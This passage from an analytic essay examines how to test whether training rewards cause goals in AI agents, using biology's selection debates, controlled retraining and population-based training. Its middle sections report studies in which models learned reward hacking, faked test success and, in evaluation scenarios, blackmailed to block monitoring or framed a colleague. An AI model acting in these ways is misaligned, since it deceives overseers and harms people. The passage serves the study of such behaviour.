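Bourrat's test gives a different result. The counterpart of β is the difference in advantage between a rewarded and an unrewarded answer in the same group. This difference is about 2.31 (1.73 + 0.58) before the change and 2 after it. Changing one answer's reward therefore changes the coefficient for the whole group, so Bourrat could say there is a group-level cause here.

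Bourrat's test doesn't catch every such influence, however. If the program subtracted the average without dividing by the standard deviation, rewarding a second answer would change the advantages from 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 to 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The other three answers would each lose 0.25, but the difference between rewarded and unrewarded answers would still be 1, so β wouldn't change. Bourrat suggests that any interaction that affects others' fitness will also change β, and this is a counterexample if advantage is treated as fitness.

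The number of *other* answers that earned a reward represents the group's influence better than the average reward does. The average can't be treated as a separate cause alongside the four rewards, because it can't change while they stay the same. The engineer can change the number of other rewarded answers without changing the reward of the answer she is interested in, and the two together determine that answer's advantage.

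| Other answers rewarded | Advantage if this answer is rewarded | Advantage if it is not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.58 | −1.00 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |

(The zeros are for groups in which all four rewards are equal. The formula would then divide by zero, and programs normally set the advantages to zero.)

The number of other rewarded answers is a group-level cause in the interventionist sense that changing it changes the advantage. It also slightly changes the effect of the answer's own reward, which adds between 1.58 and 1.73 to the advantage in every row. We don't need to decide whether the group or the answer is the "real" cause. But an engineer comparing two reward rules should not use both within the same group, because each rule would then affect the updates for answers scored under the other.

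### Causes that run in both directions

Training is a feedback loop. A robot that often visits its dock gets more practice at docking, and the resulting updates may make it visit the dock still more often. Biologists study a similar case called niche construction, in which organisms change their own surroundings, as beavers do when they build dams. Some biologists hold that natural selection and niche construction cause each other, a view known as reciprocal causation.

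Hazelwood (2023), in *An Emerging Dilemma for Reciprocal Causation*, accepts that organisms and their environments affect each other, but he denies that the two *processes* do. If selection is a causal process at the level of the population, he argues, then it consists of what individuals do in their environment, including building dams. A part does not cause the whole to which it belongs, just as the average energy of a gas's molecules does not cause its temperature. If selection is not such a process, then either it isn't a cause at all, as statisticalists believe, or it takes place in single individuals. Hazelwood thinks the last option makes no sense, because being fitter requires someone to be fitter than, and nobody can win a race with one runner. (Bourrat would reply, as he did to McLoone, that a comparison between individuals can reveal a cause that lies within each of them.)

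Hazelwood considers an interventionist objection that niche construction can cause selection. In the example, three types of organism are equally fit until an organism of type A alters the environment. Type A is then the fittest and type C the least fit, and type C dies out. Changing whether that organism altered the environment would have changed the outcome, so niche construction seems to have caused selection. Hazelwood answers that the two cannot be set independently, because intervening on niche construction also intervenes on the differences in fitness that make up selection. He allows that niche construction can cause a later change in the population.

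His answer depends on when selection is supposed to happen. If fitness is a tendency that changes as soon as the dam exists, building the dam may well be part of the selection process. But if selection means the births and deaths of the following year, someone could demolish the dam before then, so the dam and next year's survival are distinct events and the dam can cause the survival.

The step numbers in the graph of training mark the same distinction. The weights θ₁ affect the trip a₁, which affects the weights θ₂, which affect the trip a₂. Nothing in this chain causes itself, and the engineer can break it by skipping an update or substituting a recorded trip. Agents that direct their own variation would add arrows to the graph, but the steps would still come in order. Saying that the robot's exploration and "selection pressure" caused each other during training, though, would wrongly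 count the trips that earned rewards twice, because they are part of what "selection pressure" refers to here.

### What follows when the parts are not separable

When modularity fails, an engineer can still test whether a change had an effect. Suppose she replaces the reward rule in a program whose rating network shares weights with the policy, then assigns the old and new versions at random to copies of one base model. If the dock goal is much more common under the new version, the replacement caused the difference. But she can't attribute all of it to the reward rule, because the rating network may have drifted differently in the two groups. She also has little reason to expect the same result from the same rule in a program with a separate rating network. She could test this by freezing the rating network and repeating the comparison.

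Two variables that fail independent fixability are not distinct enough for one to cause the other, or for each to contribute separately to a result. Matthen and Ariew's argument from arithmetic relies on such a failure, so it leaves open whether the differences in success, or the reward rule that produced them, affected the goal.

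## Running the comparison: changing the reward and retraining

An engineer who has checked that she can replace the reward rule without altering the rest of the training program can test what the rule does to the learned goal. A sound comparison goes like this:

1. She saves one starting model and makes a copy for each training run.
2. Before training, she decides how long the runs will last, how she will test for the goal and what result will count as having it.
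3. She assigns the reward rules to the copies at random and gives every run its own seed.
4. She includes a neutral control, a group of runs in which the reward is independent of performance while all else stays the same.
5. She keeps one copy that gets no reward training and tests it too.
6. Someone who doesn't know which rule each robot trained under scores the tests.

Random assignment matters even when the copies are identical, because the runs can still differ in other ways. If she started all the docking runs first and then installed a software update before starting the others, the update could explain any difference between the groups. She must also count the runs that go badly, including any in which the robot never learns to drive. Blind scoring matters because a scorer who expects a robot to have the goal is more likely to see it in borderline cases, such as when the robot goes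 round the barrier and stops a metre short of the dock.

A coin toss makes a good neutral reward. Unlike a constant reward, it keeps the weights moving, although it carries no information about docking.

### Twenty runs under each of three rules

In an invented experiment, 20 robots train with a reward for docking, 20 with a reward for cleaning floors and 20 with a random reward. The dock goal appears in 15 of the docking group, 5 of the cleaning group and 11 of the random group. For two groups of n runs, in which shares p₁ and p₀ acquire the goal, the difference and its approximate 95 per cent interval are

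(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

| Comparison | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Docking reward and cleaning reward | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| Docking reward and random reward | 0.20 | −0.09 to 0.49 |
| Random reward and cleaning reward | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The difference of 0.50 is useful to a company choosing between two products, because it shows that the robots would have had the dock goal less often if the company had rewarded clean floors. But it doesn't show that the docking reward did much to produce the goal, because the cleaning reward may have made the goal less common. The comparison with random reward measures what the docking reward adds to training in which reward is unrelated to performance. Here the best estimate is only 0.20, and the data are compatible with no effect or with an effect of nearly 0.50. If the shares stayed the same,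 she would need about 42 runs in each group before the interval excluded zero.

The untrained copy helps explain why 11 of the 20 robots in the random group have the dock goal. If the copy already has the goal, random training removed it from the other 9, and the docking reward may only have preserved it. If the copy lacks the goal, random training somehow produced it in the 11.

The sample size in this comparison is the number of training runs, so the engineer has a sample of 20 robots per group no matter how many buildings she tests each one in.

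### Random rewards and mathematics

An experiment on mathematical ability showed the value of a random-reward group. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small language model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO, a method that scores answers against one another. They changed only the reward rule between training runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of the problems in the MATH-500 test.

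| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the starting model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Putting some answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The correct-answer reward raised accuracy by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 points more than random reward did. Anyone who had tried only the correct-answer reward would have credited it with the whole gain. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

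Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, usually gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse. So the effect of a reward rule depended heavily on the starting model, and Shao and colleagues warn against generalizing from Qwen alone.

According to the revised version of their paper, random rewards can improve a model because of clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one round of updates may change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the limit is 20 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach the limit only at 1.08, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never stops its rise. Either token can fall by 20 per cent. Random rewards push tokens up as often as down, but the limit blocks more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so the model drifts towards whatever it already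 tended to do.

To test this, the researchers removed clipping in three ways and trained with random rewards for 650 steps. The steady improvement disappeared, and runs with different seeds got better or worse by chance. A team with only one such run could therefore have reported either result.

This model already tended to write Python code while reasoning, though it couldn't run it. Random-reward training raised the share of answers containing Python from 65 to 95.6 per cent. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, but the same opening cut one Llama model's accuracy from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. The gain from rewarding boxed answers vanished when the reward also required that they contain no Python. Adding the same requirement to the wrong-answer reward left its gain on MATH-500 intact. Writing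 code was therefore one way the model became more accurate, but probably not the only one.

Other researchers doubt that the model was getting better at mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the contrast between Qwen and Llama but attributes it to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that the Qwen model, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On a test without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that uninformative rewards shift the model towards retrieving memorised answers.

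The size of the gains is also in doubt, because measuring it requires an accurate starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers with official or standardized ones, and argue that some papers understated how good the models were before training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests one reason, which is that the test prompt didn't match the format the model was used to, and this lowered its starting score. Part of the measured gain would then come from the model adapting to the format.

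The clipping explanation is also disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random reward mainly change how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that two starting models changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers with random rewards. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, the result also depended heavily on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem. *Checking the Checkers* calls the dispute unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

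These experiments show that training with random reward can cause a behaviour, writing code, and raise a test score, but none of them measured a goal. A random-reward group may change a great deal, so the engineer also needs an untrained copy.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, offers closer evidence of a learned goal. For example, a program that exits before any tests run may be scored as having passed them all. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned such tricks in the company's own coding environments also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful aims. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct emergent misalignment. The team also found that a system prompt presenting the hacking as acceptable largely prevented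 the wider misconduct, though the models still hacked.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated both results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and used the system prompt to describe some ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time. They then put the models in invented scenarios. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop the company from adopting a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking securities rules, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. They computed an average score for each run from these scenarios and an automated audit for eight signs of misconduct.

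Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while models trained with the environment's loopholes patched scored lower. Patching changed which programs could earn reward, so it was close to replacing the reward rule. It may also have changed how much reward the models earned, and therefore the size of their updates. Comparison with a group trained on random rewards could have checked for this. Models that never discovered how to cheat also stayed well behaved, but this is weaker evidence because whatever kept them from cheating may also have kept them from other misconduct.

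In another group, the loopholes stayed open, but the prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models also cheated, but their misconduct scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat. The reward rule was the same with and without that sentence, but it had a much larger effect on later conduct without it. The claim that the reward caused the misalignment is therefore true only for a specified training prompt.

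Jose and Stastny also tried changing the starting model by first training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke approvingly of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, all higher than in any of the five runs without the documents. There are 126 ways to choose four of the nine runs, and only the actual choice gives a difference this large, so the probability of such a result by chance is 1 in 126, or 0.008. This calculation treats each run as one observation, because pooling thousands of test responses would have made the result look more certain than nine runs can justify.

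A different set of documents linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. Neither these documents nor the reward training alone made the model much more likely to judge actions this way, but the combination did. A team that varied only the reward would have seen a clear effect only if it started with the model trained on the documents.

Small amounts of earlier training data can also matter. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) report in *Countdown-Code* that when only 1 per cent of the examples in an earlier phase of training contained hacking, the model returned to hacking during reinforcement learning. If only one of two companies had that 1 per cent in its earlier data, the same reward rule could appear to teach hacking at that company but not at the other.

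### Replications that found less

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute used four open models and a control in which they disabled the hacks but left the rest of the training unchanged. Most of their models learned to hack, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. The control models sometimes drifted towards misconduct too, so if the researchers had compared the hacking models only with the untrained model, they would have attributed that drift to hacking.

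Their results also varied by seed. After training on documents that described the hacks, two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague in 65 and 39 per cent of trials. If each figure rests on 100 trials, as in Jose and Stastny's version, the 26-point gap is nearly four standard errors, which is too large to come from chance in the testing alone, so the two runs had learned different dispositions from the same reward rule. For most of the results, the researchers hand-picked a version of the model saved just after hacking peaked. This helps to find misconduct, but a control run has no such peak, so choosing a point in training in advance would have made the comparison fairer.

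Golechha and colleagues also tried six versions of the training prompt. The most misconduct came from the prompts that encouraged or excused hacking, contrary to Anthropic's result. In a reply to a reader, they agreed that low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from this. They ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of the prompt from the variation between seeds.

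In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no misconduct beyond the reward hacking itself. They trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in a varied set of coding environments without telling them about the loopholes. Both learned to hack. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and at one point it replaced a system program with a dummy that always reported success. But both models scored about zero for misconduct on the tests from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring scenario. It had also done so before training, so the reward wasn't responsible.

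They then tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models during training never to hack, so that every successful hack also disobeyed an instruction. This made almost no difference, although both models can become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples. The researchers suggest that learning a varied set of hacks may teach a model a collection of tricks, whereas learning a few universal hacks may teach it to see itself as a cheat. They also say that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned.

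A commenter on their post recalls several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way, which failed and were never published. If that is right, the method works less often than it appears to from the published successes. A set of runs planned in advance and reported in full, including the failures, would be better evidence than another striking transcript.

The hacking models' behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings may be the most informative result about their goals. In one maze, a model could search the computer, find the file that calculated its reward and exploit it. The models did exploit the file when they found it, but they rarely looked. Yudelson and Ivanov infer that training had taught the models a set of tricks and at most a weak drive towards reward. The exploitable reward caused a behaviour that carried over to similar tasks, but the evidence for a learned goal is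 thin.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) made the most direct change to a reward rule in this literature, using graders that rewarded either incorrect or correct answers in a narrow subject. Models rewarded for incorrect answers became increasingly misaligned in general. Since a reward is a single number and contains no example of bad conduct, the general pattern must have come from the model itself. Models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it, so the starting point again mattered. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) mentions a later experiment on open models in which even rewards that seemed harmless were enough to produce this effect. These results are good evidence that a reward rule can cause a broad change in conduct. Showing that the change amounts to a goal would require finding an outcome that the models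 keep pursuing when the usual means stop working.

### The same answers under a different prompt

The sentence that excused hacking in Jose and Stastny's experiment is an example of inoculation prompting. Two teams introduced the technique in 2025 for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took short maths problems and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned to do both. They then trained another model on the same answers, with the line "You always speak in Spanish" added to each example. Tested without that line, this model wrote in English but still often used capitals.

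The researchers changed only the prompt that accompanied the answers. Their explanation is that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising to the model, which can already speak Spanish on request, so training puts less pressure on its weights to make it speak Spanish in general.

They also applied the method to emergent misalignment. A model that learns to write insecure code may start to express hostility to people in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this hostility, though the model still learned to write insecure code.

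Any fixed prompt might have a similar effect for a simpler reason. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke showed that when every training example begins with the same arbitrary text, a model may display what it learned only when that text is present. Removing the text for the test then hides the learned behavior, whatever the text said. When they varied the wording of the prompt across training examples, this effect shrank, and the wanted traits reappeared in the test along with more of the unwanted ones.

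Tan and colleagues partly answered this objection with a placebo prompt, which closely resembled an effective prompt but didn't mention any flaw in the code. It failed to prevent misalignment, so the prompt's meaning mattered in that setting. But they also found that a model trained with the effective prompt could still show the wider misconduct when told "You write insecure code" during testing. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide misalignment until such a trigger appears. An engineer who tests her robots only under standard conditions might therefore conclude that changing the prompt had removed a goal when it had only made the goal conditional.

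The examples can also differ in ways the experimenter didn't intend. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a model on risky and safe financial advice, and the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and the model then resisted further bad training. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, and most of the apparently rapid cure disappeared. The first comparison was not a valid intervention on the quality of the advice because it also changed the length.

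### Filtering out the cheating

If an update strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer, removing every bad answer may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged it to exploit the tests. They used a judge model to filter out the answers that did so, then trained models on the remaining answers without the encouraging prompt. The final set had only 146 examples, so they also checked many by hand and found two or three hacks that the judge had missed.

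GPT-4o-mini still became more likely to exploit tests, probably because of the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of these passages mentioned a test case, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests and 20 per cent noted that a test was wrong. The model may have learned to think about the tests, which sometimes leads to cheating. Alex Turner, who had argued that reward strengthens the computations that produce an action, took the result as support for his view.

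The comparison doesn't quite establish this. As one commenter pointed out, a training update favours whatever change most easily makes the same text more likely, and that change may not strengthen the computation that first produced the text. Another commenter suggested training on the answers without the reasoning. If cheating then no longer increased, the original increase probably came from training on the reasoning.

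The direction of the effect also depended on the starting model. GPT-4o hacked more after this training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with, did so less. Every model hacked more than it did after standard training, so the change of prompt made a difference in all of them. (Standard training kept the encouraging prompt, and models trained that way may have learned to hack only on request.)

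Since the models imitated selected answers, this was not a direct test of a reward rule. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. The researchers had a model answer under a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour, then updated it as if the answer had followed a prompt that permitted it. The model became less likely to flatter users or tamper with the tests, although the reward rule was unchanged. According to the researchers' summary, reversing the two prompts strongly encourages misbehaviour. A company could therefore use one reward rule and get more or less cheating depending on how it changes the prompt between the answer and the update. Comparing reward rules requires keeping that step the same.

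### Traits passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, filtering may fail even when the data looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Although the data never mentioned cats, a "student" model trained on it sometimes showed a preference for cats as well, and answered a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!" The experiment changed the teacher's instruction and kept the task the same.

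This offers another explanation for a result that someone might attribute to reward. It isn't evidence that reward causes goals, because no reward was involved. If the engineer trains robots on recorded trips by an earlier robot that sought the dock, the earlier robot's influence may remain even if she first removes every trip that ended there.

Azarbal's team considered whether subliminal learning explained their result. They concluded that it couldn't be the full explanation, because it should not pass between different base models and their filtered answers affected several. Subliminal learning may also depend on the training method, as the title of the 2026 paper implies. Other teams have found it in Qwen and Gemma models, but it may occur mainly with LoRA, a common method that saves computing power by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so,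 the engineer has less reason to worry about it when she trains all of the weights.

### When retraining costs too much

Training one large model can cost so much that nobody will repeat it 60 times. Researchers can instead estimate what would have happened without a particular training example. This is called data attribution. One method, the influence function, starts from the finished model and asks how its weights would shift if the training had left out example i:

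Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here n is the number of examples, ∇ℓᵢ is the slope of the model's error on example i, and H describes how sharply the average error curves around the final weights. Multiplying this shift by the slope of a measured behaviour gives the predicted change in that behaviour.

We can check the formula on a model with one weight. If we fit the weight to 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimizing half the squared error, we get their average, 4. At that point the slope of the error on the last example is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1. Dividing by the number of examples, the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the weight by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate is tolerable here, but in a large network the weights have rarely settled at a minimum, and nobody can calculate H exactly.

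Redundant examples are another problem. If two recordings each suffice to teach a robot where the dock is, removing either one changes nothing, so both may get a score near zero even though removing both could eliminate the goal. Researchers can score groups of examples instead, but they have to guess which groups to try. They also need a behaviour that changes smoothly with the weights, such as the probability of turning towards the dock at one junction, whereas a goal involves many such choices in many buildings.

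Reinforcement learning adds the problem that the robot produces its own data. Leaving out one trip would have changed the weights and therefore all the later trips, but the formula treats those later trips as fixed. An estimate might correctly identify the trips that mattered most without showing what the robot would have done under another reward rule, since that rule would have led to different trips.

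Attribution is therefore more useful for choosing an experiment than for replacing one. If the estimates point to a few thousand recordings of docking robots, the engineer can retrain with and without them, perhaps on a smaller network. Results from a smaller network may not carry over to the large one, as the contrast between Qwen and Llama under random reward suggests. She could also start from a saved copy of the large model and repeat only the last stage of training with different reward rules. This is still an intervention, and it takes much less compute than full retraining, but it tests only the rewards applied after that copy was saved, and the goal may have formed before then.

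## What populations of agents can and cannot show

In a population of agents, some agents replace others, and a few lines of code determine which. An engineer can change this selection code without changing the reward rule. It is hard to find an equivalent when training adjusts a single network.

### Copying as a separate step

In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company, proposed a way to tune the settings that engineers usually choose by trial and error, such as the step size of the update. In one version it works like this:

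1. The program starts a few dozen agents, each with its own weights and settings.
2. Each agent trains on its own for a while, with ordinary updates.
3. The program scores every agent's recent performance.
4. An agent in the worst fifth discards its weights and settings and takes over those of an agent picked at random from the best fifth.
5. The program varies the copied settings, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.
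6. The agents go back to training.

The score in step 3 can differ from the signal the agents learn from in step 2. When Jaderberg and colleagues applied the method to translation, the networks learned to predict the next word, but the program chose which networks to copy by their BLEU score, which measures how closely a whole translation matches a human one.

Performance can thus affect a robot's goal in two ways. The robot may seek the dock because it learned to from its own rewards, or because the program overwrote its weights with those of a robot that already did. An engineer can separate these effects by replacing the rule in step 4 with a lottery. The same number of robots have their weights overwritten at the same moments, but the program picks at random which robots to overwrite and which to copy. Learning and variation don't change.

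This kind of neutral control has a precedent in artificial life, a field that studies evolution in software. In the 1990s the philosopher Mark Bedau, the physicist Norman Packard and others wanted to know whether simulated organisms were adapting or whether some types lasted by luck. Beside each simulation they ran a "neutral shadow", which can't be done for the fossil record. Whenever an organism reproduced or died in the simulation, a randomly chosen organism did the same in the shadow, which had the same mutation rate. If a type did far better in the simulation than any type did in the shadow, its own features had probably helped it.

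The control is necessary because random copying also makes a population uniform. Suppose 10 of 20 robots have the dock goal, and in each of 400 copying events one random robot copies another's weights. The chance that two robots picked from the population differ in whether they have the goal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2/(20 × 19) per event, so it falls from 53 per cent to about 6. Most such populations will end up uniform or nearly so, about half with the goal and half without. If an engineer runs one population with copying by score and all 20 robots end up seeking the dock, she has only one observation, and random copying would have produced much the same result almost half the time. Even if the goal took over in 9 of 10 populations with copying by score and 5 of 10 with random copying, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14 per cent of the time.

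With enough populations, she can vary the robots' own rewards and the copying rule independently. The invented results below show the percentage of populations in which most robots end up with the dock goal.

| Reward in each robot's own training | Copying by docking score | Random copying |
|---|---|---|
| For docking | 90 | 70 |
| Random | 60 | 30 |

Copying by score adds 20 points where the robots' own rewards already favour docking and 30 points where they don't. Both the reward and the copying rule are causes here, but the result can't be divided into a fixed percentage for each. The reward alone adds 40 points and copying alone adds 30, but together they add only 60.

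This is a very strong case for causalists. A switch in the program implements Millstein's distinction between discriminate and indiscriminate sampling, and flipping it doesn't change the robots, their buildings or their own rewards. Painting the trees, by contrast, changed the moths' surroundings. Statisticalists can reply that the engineer has changed the copying code, and that the code and the robots are the only causes. But they would have to accept that making copying depend on performance changes the outcome, which is most of what people mean when they say that selection shaped a population.

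The experiment doesn't show which trait was selected *for*. A robot with a well-chosen step size may score highly despite having an unhelpful goal, and both may be copied into the next round. Copying only the settings, or only the weights, would help separate selection for the step size from selection for the goal. Jaderberg and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind but measured performance, not goals.

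### Selecting the reward itself

Selection among agents can also determine what they find rewarding. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), by David Ackley and Michael Littman, describes an early example, a simulation of animals living among plants, trees and predators. Each animal inherited two neural networks. One stayed fixed for life and rated how good the animal's situation was. The other chose the animal's moves and learned from whether the rating went up or down. The researchers specified no reward. An animal whose inherited ratings led it to food lived longer and left more offspring, which inherited the ratings but not what the parent had learned.

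Ackley and Littman compared these animals with others that could only evolve, only learn, or do neither, and with a group that moved at random. Populations that could both evolve and learn were the most likely to survive to the end of the simulation. In one long-lived population, they also tracked how quickly different genes changed, using genes with no function as a neutral control. Early on, the genes for rating plants were unusually stable, which suggests that changes to them were harmful. Later, the genes for an inborn response to plants were more stable than the genes for rating them. This comparison can show that a gene mattered, but not what it was good for.

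In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched directly for the best reward rule rather than evolving one. An agent lived in a small grid with two boxes that could contain food, and its "fitness" was the number of times it ate. The researchers tried many reward rules with the same learning algorithm and kept the one that led to the highest fitness. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half. The best rules rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating. An agent with such a rule practised on empty boxes, so it was ready when the food appeared, while an agent rewarded only for eating received no reward to learn from during the first 10,000 steps.

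Since the environment and the learner stayed the same from one rule to the next, these were interventions on the reward rule, and they are good evidence that the rule affected what the agents did. They also count against assuming that a search that favours eating will produce an agent that cares only about food.

The largest experiment of this kind used a version of the video game Quake III in which two teams try to capture each other's flag. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019), in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents at once. Wins come too rarely and too late to teach an agent much about each move, so ordinary updates trained each agent on its own internal rewards for events such as picking up the flag. The program copied the agents that won more often. The copies inherited both the weights and the internal rewards,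 which the program occasionally changed by 20 per cent. The agents reached a rating of about 1,600 on the Elo scale used in chess, compared with about 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones.

Versions of the agent trained on hand-chosen rewards for game events were weaker than the full agent, and versions trained on match results alone were weaker still. These versions differed from the full agent in more than the source of their rewards, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of selecting the rewards. A neutral control would have let the internal rewards vary in the same way but copied agents at random. That would also have changed the opponents, because the agents played one another and their success depended on which other agents were common. A second test could avoid this problem by training new agents on the final internal rewards, held fixed, against a fixed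 set of opponents.

### Equal rewards and unequal shares

A selection argument usually predicts that training will favour whichever policy earns the most. Often several policies earn the same. The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, shows what copying by success does in that case, in a population large enough for luck not to matter:

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

Here wᵢ is the share of the population that follows policy i, rᵢ is that policy's average reward, and r̄ is the average reward over the whole population. The difference in brackets is reward minus a benchmark, as in the simplest update rule for a single network.

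Suppose three policies start with shares of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 and earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.40, so the shares begin to change at rates of 0.06, 0.18 and −0.24. The first two always grow by the same factor, so the second stays three times as common as the first. The shares end at 0.25, 0.75 and 0.

The reward difference eliminated the third policy, but it did not make the second more common than the first. An intervention shows this. If the first two policies swap starting shares and the rewards stay the same, their final shares swap too. An observer who saw only the final population might well conclude that selection had favoured the second policy over the first.

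A single network can behave like such a population if it follows policy i with probability wᵢ. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a network of this kind in which each policy has an adjustable score ηᵢ. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, with wᵢ proportional to e raised to the power ηᵢ. Ordinary gradient training changes the scores at the rate

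dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

The factor wᵢ now acts on the score, so a common policy gains score faster than a rare one with the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that policies with less than the highest reward vanish, and that any initial advantage among the remaining policies keeps growing. The *natural* gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, removes the extra factor and gives the replicator equation exactly.

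The paper leaves open how far the advantage grows, but a little algebra gives the answer for the invented case. The paper shows that the difference between e^(−η₁) and e^(−η₂) stays constant when the first two rewards are equal. The sum of the three scores also stays constant, because their rates of change add up to zero. So as the third score falls without limit, the second rises without limit and the first levels off. When the third policy's share is down to 1 per cent, the second has about 95 per cent and the first about 4, and the second's share eventually approaches 100 per cent.

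| How the shares change | First policy | Second policy | Third policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Replicator equation | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Ordinary gradient on the scores | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copying by reward in a small population | Takes over with probability 0.25 | Takes over with probability 0.75 | 0 |

In the last row, one of the two equally good policies eventually replaces the other because the population is small and chance affects how often each is copied. Every row has the same rewards and starting shares, so the update method is a cause of which policy the system ends up with.

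Barzdukas and colleagues ran an experiment that happens to resemble this case. They labelled multiple-choice questions with years and fine-tuned a language model on transcripts from a mixture of three policies. The first (80 per cent of transcripts) answered questions labelled 2024 and refused later ones. The second (15 per cent) answered questions up to 2025, and the third (5 per cent) answered questions up to 2026. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, which both the second and third policies could answer. If those two had kept their ratio of three to one, the second would have finished with at most 75 per cent. It reached 81 per cent, which fits a growing advantage. However, the excess is small, and the model had learned the original mixture only approximately.

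Further training on questions from 2026 brought the 2026 policy to 96 per cent. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero because no policy in the mixture answered them. Reward changed which existing policy the model followed but did not create a new one.

Another of the researchers' experiments used just two policies, called Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. Rewarding correct answers under label A made the model follow Alice almost always. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under A and fell from 0.40 to zero under B. Rewarding correct answers under B had the opposite effect. The reward rule was the same in both cases, so the choice of training questions made the difference. But the researchers had installed both policies beforehand. They present the result as proof that training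 can work by selecting between existing policies, and they don't claim that it usually does.

### Shared equations and different causes

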